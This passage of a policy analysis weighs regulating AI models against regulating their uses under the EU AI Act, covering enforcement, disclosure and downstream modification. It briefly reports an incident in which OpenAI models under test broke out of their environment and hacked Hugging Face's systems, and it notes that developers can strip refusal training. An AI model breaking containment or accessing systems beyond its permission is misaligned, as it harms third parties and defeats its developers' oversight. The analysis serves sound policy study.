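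The industry was divided. The German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies, backed the three governments in November 2023 and warned against obligations that would put European model developers at a disadvantage. But it also wrote that the burden of basic standards "needs to be shared along the value chain", since the firms that deploy models are more numerous and often small. It argued that without adequate documentation, those firms face legal liability they cannot manage. They may then prefer suppliers rich enough to promise to cover their customers' legal costs, which would strengthen the largest developers. On this reasoning, some duties on models could help smaller European developers find customers.

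Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, criticized the governments' plan more strongly, writing that it "shifts all compliance and liability costs" from the biggest AI companies to thousands of downstream users (Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*). "All" is an exaggeration because the plan included compulsory model cards, though these would have done little to repair a faulty model.

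### Contracts and soft commitments

One objection is that the firms could settle this by contract. The hiring-software firm knows what information it needs and can refuse to buy access without it. Contracts can also fit each case more closely than a general law.

Contracts work best between firms of similar strength. A small firm often has to accept the supplier's standard terms, and a job applicant has no say in them. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* describes how Anthropic cut off a downstream company's access to its Claude models when that company was moving closer to a rival. That dispute was about access, not documentation, but a firm that can lose its model this way is in a weak position to demand detailed test results.

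Parliament chose to regulate the contracts themselves. Its text required a written supply agreement and provided that a small company would not be bound by unfair terms a larger one imposed on it. One example was a term that let the supplier alone decide whether its documentation was adequate. The adopted Act kept the written agreement but left out the rule on unfair terms.

Engler and Renda had proposed a middle course in September 2022, in a paper that the Future of Life Institute helped to fund. They thought the Commission's draft assumed too simple a value chain, and distinguished seven arrangements. A company may:

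1. build a system for its own use;
2. build one for a client as a contractor;
3. sell access to a system through an application or API;
4. sell software that the customer trains on its own data;
5. sell a product that keeps learning from the customer's data;
6. train a model that another company fine-tunes;
7. combine several existing systems into a new one.

One proposal for dividing the duties starts from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most effectively identify a risk and reduce it. But the company best able to detect a risk may not be the one best able to act on it. When a customer trains software it has bought on its own data, the vendor controls the code and the customer controls the data, so neither can assess the whole system.

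Engler and Renda favoured soft commitments for providers of general-purpose models. Providers would say which uses they had designed the model for, which they considered unsafe and what precautions they recommended, and a voluntary code of conduct would set out how to follow the principles of trustworthy AI. This approach avoids asking a provider to foresee every use, but it would have helped the hiring-software firm only as far as the model provider was willing. They seem to have recognised this problem, because they suggested something firmer for high-risk products built through an API. Lawmakers could require the model provider to collaborate with the downstream firm, including after the product went on sale, or encourage it to hand over the model with extensive documentation. Companies that make their money by keeping their models closed have an obvious reason to refuse to hand them over.

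### Trade secrets

The German AI Association also worried that developers would have to reveal proprietary information. Parliament answered that companies would disclose trade secrets under the supply agreements only after taking measures to keep them confidential. This is a reasonable answer for information that goes to one customer under a confidentiality agreement, but a weaker one for the register, where a developer would have had to describe its data sources and computing power.

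A downstream firm rarely needs the provider's most valuable secrets. To judge a hiring tool, it needs to know how the model performs for different groups of people, and the provider can share that without handing over the training data. The duty on data quality is the exception, because the firm may have to rely on a summary that it cannot verify, and stronger protection for secrets makes the summary less useful.

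### When the customer changes the model

Downstream firms can also add risks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that a firm may make a model more capable or weaken the provider's safety features. For instance, a provider might train its model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and another developer might undo that training. Some developers do this deliberately, while others cause harm through a legitimate improvement.

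This weakens the claim that duties on model providers are enough, but it does not make them useless. Williams and colleagues consider three responses, each with a drawback:

- Lawmakers could regulate the modifiers directly, but these are numerous and varied, and may know too little about the original model to identify the risks they add.
- They could require model providers to guard against dangerous modifications, but providers cannot foresee them all and may become too restrictive.
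- They could rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law, which may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both model providers and those who modify the models, along with some duties on providers. They recommend targeted rules for modifiers if modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

One can sometimes find out which company caused a problem. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and repeating the test on it. If the original does not produce the harmful output, the fault probably lies in the modification or in how the firm used the model. This is good evidence but not proof, since a modification may expose a weakness that was already there.

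The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also address when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. A modifier may count as the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is therefore 2 × 10^24. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, as Freshfields explains.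 The original provider may still have duties (Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

A hiring-software firm that fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand CVs will be far below that threshold. It still has all the high-risk duties as the provider of its hiring tool, but it does not become a model provider. This spares small firms a second set of obligations. However, a modifier can remove safety training with very little computing power, so the presumption misses some of the modifications that matter most. The Commission can still decide case by case that a modification is significant. Hacker and Holweg would change the test itself to combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk.

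## What the evidence since 2024 shows on the points in dispute

In 2023 both sides argued mostly from forecasts. Events since then partly test three disputed points: whether a model can be dangerous before anyone chooses a use for it, whether firms that build on models get the information they need, and whether models or uses are easier to supervise.

### Danger before anyone chooses a use

If risk lies in the application, as the three governments wrote, serious harm should appear only once somebody uses a model in an application. Harm could come earlier, while the developer is the only company involved, if some dangers are already present in the model.

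According to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The incident involved no customer or finished product, so a law that regulated only applications would probably not have covered it.

OpenAI, as the developer, was the only company that could have carried a duty here, even if testing counts as a use. Supporters of regulating uses could reasonably argue that it does, since OpenAI set the models a task and built the environment that failed to contain them. They could also cite *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), which argues that the risks of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, depend on the tools and permissions people give them.

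It is unclear whether the adopted Act covers such tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market (quoted in Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*). Lawyers say this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*.

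Other provisions suggest the opposite. A provider must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the compute threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents that result from a model's development as well as its use. As worded, the exemption ends once a model is on the market, so it may matter whether a company was testing a new model or one it already sold.

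OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The Act is not quite clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The July incident is therefore good evidence that danger can arise before there is any product, but not that the Act deals with that danger well. It has no bearing on harms such as bias in hiring, which arise only when someone uses the model on people.

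A commercial decision by Anthropic suggests that a model's risk depends on both its capabilities and its conditions of use. In November 2026 the company released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic would have little reason to add the safeguards if the model had no dangerous capabilities, or to sell it to the public if capability alone determined the risk. This is evidence of what one developer believes rather than a measurement of harm. Anthropic, as the model provider, also sets both the safeguards and the conditions of access, so even the part of the risk that depends on use is partly under its control.

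Where lawmakers can describe a harm precisely, a rule on products may be enough. The Digital Omnibus bans "nudification" systems, which produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Suppliers may not put such systems on the market without adequate technical safeguards, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The ban therefore seems to cover a general image generator whose provider never advertised it for this purpose but did nothing to prevent such use. The provider might have to change the underlying model to comply. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect.

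The Commission has also designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. That law requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. These duties depend on the size of the service and would stay the same if OpenAI replaced the model behind it. Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed something similar for very large models in 2023. Both measures deal with harms that appear in a finished product, where supporters of regulating uses expected to find them. Neither was designed to prevent a break-in during testing.

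### Information for downstream firms

Opponents of binding duties assumed that customer pressure, contracts and light-touch model cards would give downstream firms most of what they needed. Supporters believed developers would keep disclosing too little until a law with penalties made them disclose more.

The best available test of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 indicators covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much computation it used for training.

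| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public sources, searched by the team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by 7 companies, team research on 6 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. The team asked companies to write reports, and each company published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This suggests that companies could have disclosed more before they were asked.

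The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators for the first time and set a higher bar for several of them. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly: DeepSeek received 32 points, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for nearly half of the 17-point fall.

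Some of the decline in transparency looks real, though. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta dropped from 60 points to 31, and Mistral lost 37. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a decline however strict the indicators are. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

The results do not fit either forecast neatly. IBM scored 95 before any authority could enforce the Act's duties on models. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which fits the argument that paying customers can obtain information. But many downstream firms will want a model from a larger developer, and Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI were among six companies that earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The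 three governments' model card would have included the number of parameters. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a customer cannot tell how much of a good result comes from test questions that were in the training data.

The Index scores public disclosure, so it only indirectly tests what downstream firms receive. Under Article 53, a model provider can send its documentation to customers privately, so a company could score badly and still inform them well. Companies that signed the code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. The code may have led them to disclose more, or more open companies may have been more willing to sign it.

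The Act's own duties also leave gaps. Meyers and colleagues wrote their paper for CERRE, a think tank on regulation, with support from Amazon and Microsoft among others. They found that a provider of a systemic-risk model must report a serious incident to the authorities but has no specific duty to tell the firms that build on the model. If an insurer found that a model discriminates against people with certain names and told the model provider, a hiring-software firm using the same model might never hear of it. The Act doesn't require the insurer to tell the provider either.

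Providers of models below the systemic-risk threshold have no specific duty to report incidents, even if someone dies. Meyers and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have wanted to spare these providers from monitoring their customers' products. That aim is reasonable, but a duty to pass on what a provider already knows would be much less of a burden than a duty to monitor. The written agreement that the Act requires between a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers could fill some of the gap, if the smaller firm can negotiate good terms.

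Meyers and colleagues want every company in the chain to share the information others need once a product is on the market. They would leave much of the detail to guidance and contracts, because fixed roles may soon be outdated. One product may combine several models, and the Act's scheme barely covers cloud platforms that offer many companies' models.

Gardhouse and colleagues, two of whom work at The Future Society, find a related problem with AI agents. A company that sells a high-risk agent must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice failures and stop it. To do this, the company needs detailed knowledge of how the underlying model behaves, and they think the disclosures the Act requires of model providers are not detailed enough to supply it. They also accept the other side's point that a model provider cannot foresee every risk that arises when someone connects its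 model to particular tools. Better documentation before release would therefore help but would not be enough.

The Digital Omnibus helps companies that turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. The original provider's help must now include technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and targeted access for testing. Providers that rule out high-risk uses are still exempt.

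Both papers identify gaps by reading the law, not by asking firms what they received. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, so the Office may later supply evidence of what firms received.

### Which layer a regulator can supervise

The EU already had product-safety law and authorities to enforce it, so supporters of regulating uses could expect applications to be easier to supervise. Those who favoured duties on model providers could point out that there are far fewer model developers than companies using AI, and that one office can supervise those developers for the whole EU.

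So far the rules on models are well ahead of the rules on uses. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

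The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked providers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, so even supervision of models involves some attention to uses. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

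The duties for most high-risk uses were due to start on the same day in August. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by other EU safety laws. Lawmakers wanted the necessary standards and support to be in place first. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards meant to define, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy. Meyers and colleagues observed that many member states had also not yet named their supervisory authorities in November 2025.

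This does not prove that uses are inherently harder to supervise. The rules on models would have been delayed too if they had depended on formal standards, but lawmakers chose a code of practice instead, which experts drafted in nine months. A code for hiring software might also have been quicker than formal standards.

Some of the difficulty does come from regulating uses. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% under the Act's risk categories. The study, from March 2023, tested a draft of the Act, but similar doubts remain. It is unclear, for instance, whether an agent that trains employees at work counts as a high-risk use in education. A regulator who supervises models has fewer borderline cases to settle because the compute threshold is a number, although it is a poor measure of danger.

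The AI Office's main weakness is its shortage of staff. It reportedly employed 125 people in late 2025, but they worked across six units, some of which had other tasks. According to Stan, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers took effect. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code had recommended 100 for the unit that enforces the rules on models, and 200 for the Act as a whole. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, has about 30 staff and works mostly on the risks of agents.

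Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for its senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000 in their European offices, and sometimes much more. National authorities compete for the same specialists, and Germany alone has planned 100 posts for its authority, so supervising applications instead of models would not solve the shortage. It is also unclear where the AI Office will get the computing power it needs to test the largest models.

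The duties are enforceable, but this does not yet show that they reduce harm. The requests for information show that the AI Office is willing to use its powers, but not that any model has become safer as a result. Nobody can yet compare the results of the two approaches, because the main duties on uses won't apply for another year. When the AI Office learns of a serious incident, the Commission can decide whether to intervene against a model, whereas the Act expressly requires authorities to act after a serious incident with a high-risk system.

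The Digital Omnibus has made the line between regulating models and regulating their uses less clear. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. It has all the powers of a national market authority over these systems, including the power to inspect company premises, but it still needs national help for coercive measures. There are exceptions, for example where a specialised authority already supervises the sector.

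If OpenAI sold its own tool for ranking job applicants, the AI Office would normally supervise both the tool and the model. If a small firm built the same tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise only the model. The supervisor of a use therefore depends partly on who owns the model. California and New York have gone further, with laws that base their strictest duties on characteristics of the developer, such as its size. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this avoids some classification problems but may miss capable agents from small companies.

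Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 also make the distinction between regulating models and regulating uses less clear. They would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. This is close to the good-faith exemption in the French draft of 2022. If the Commission keeps this approach, the provider of a general chatbot could face high-risk duties from December 2027 even if it never advertised the chatbot for a high-risk use.
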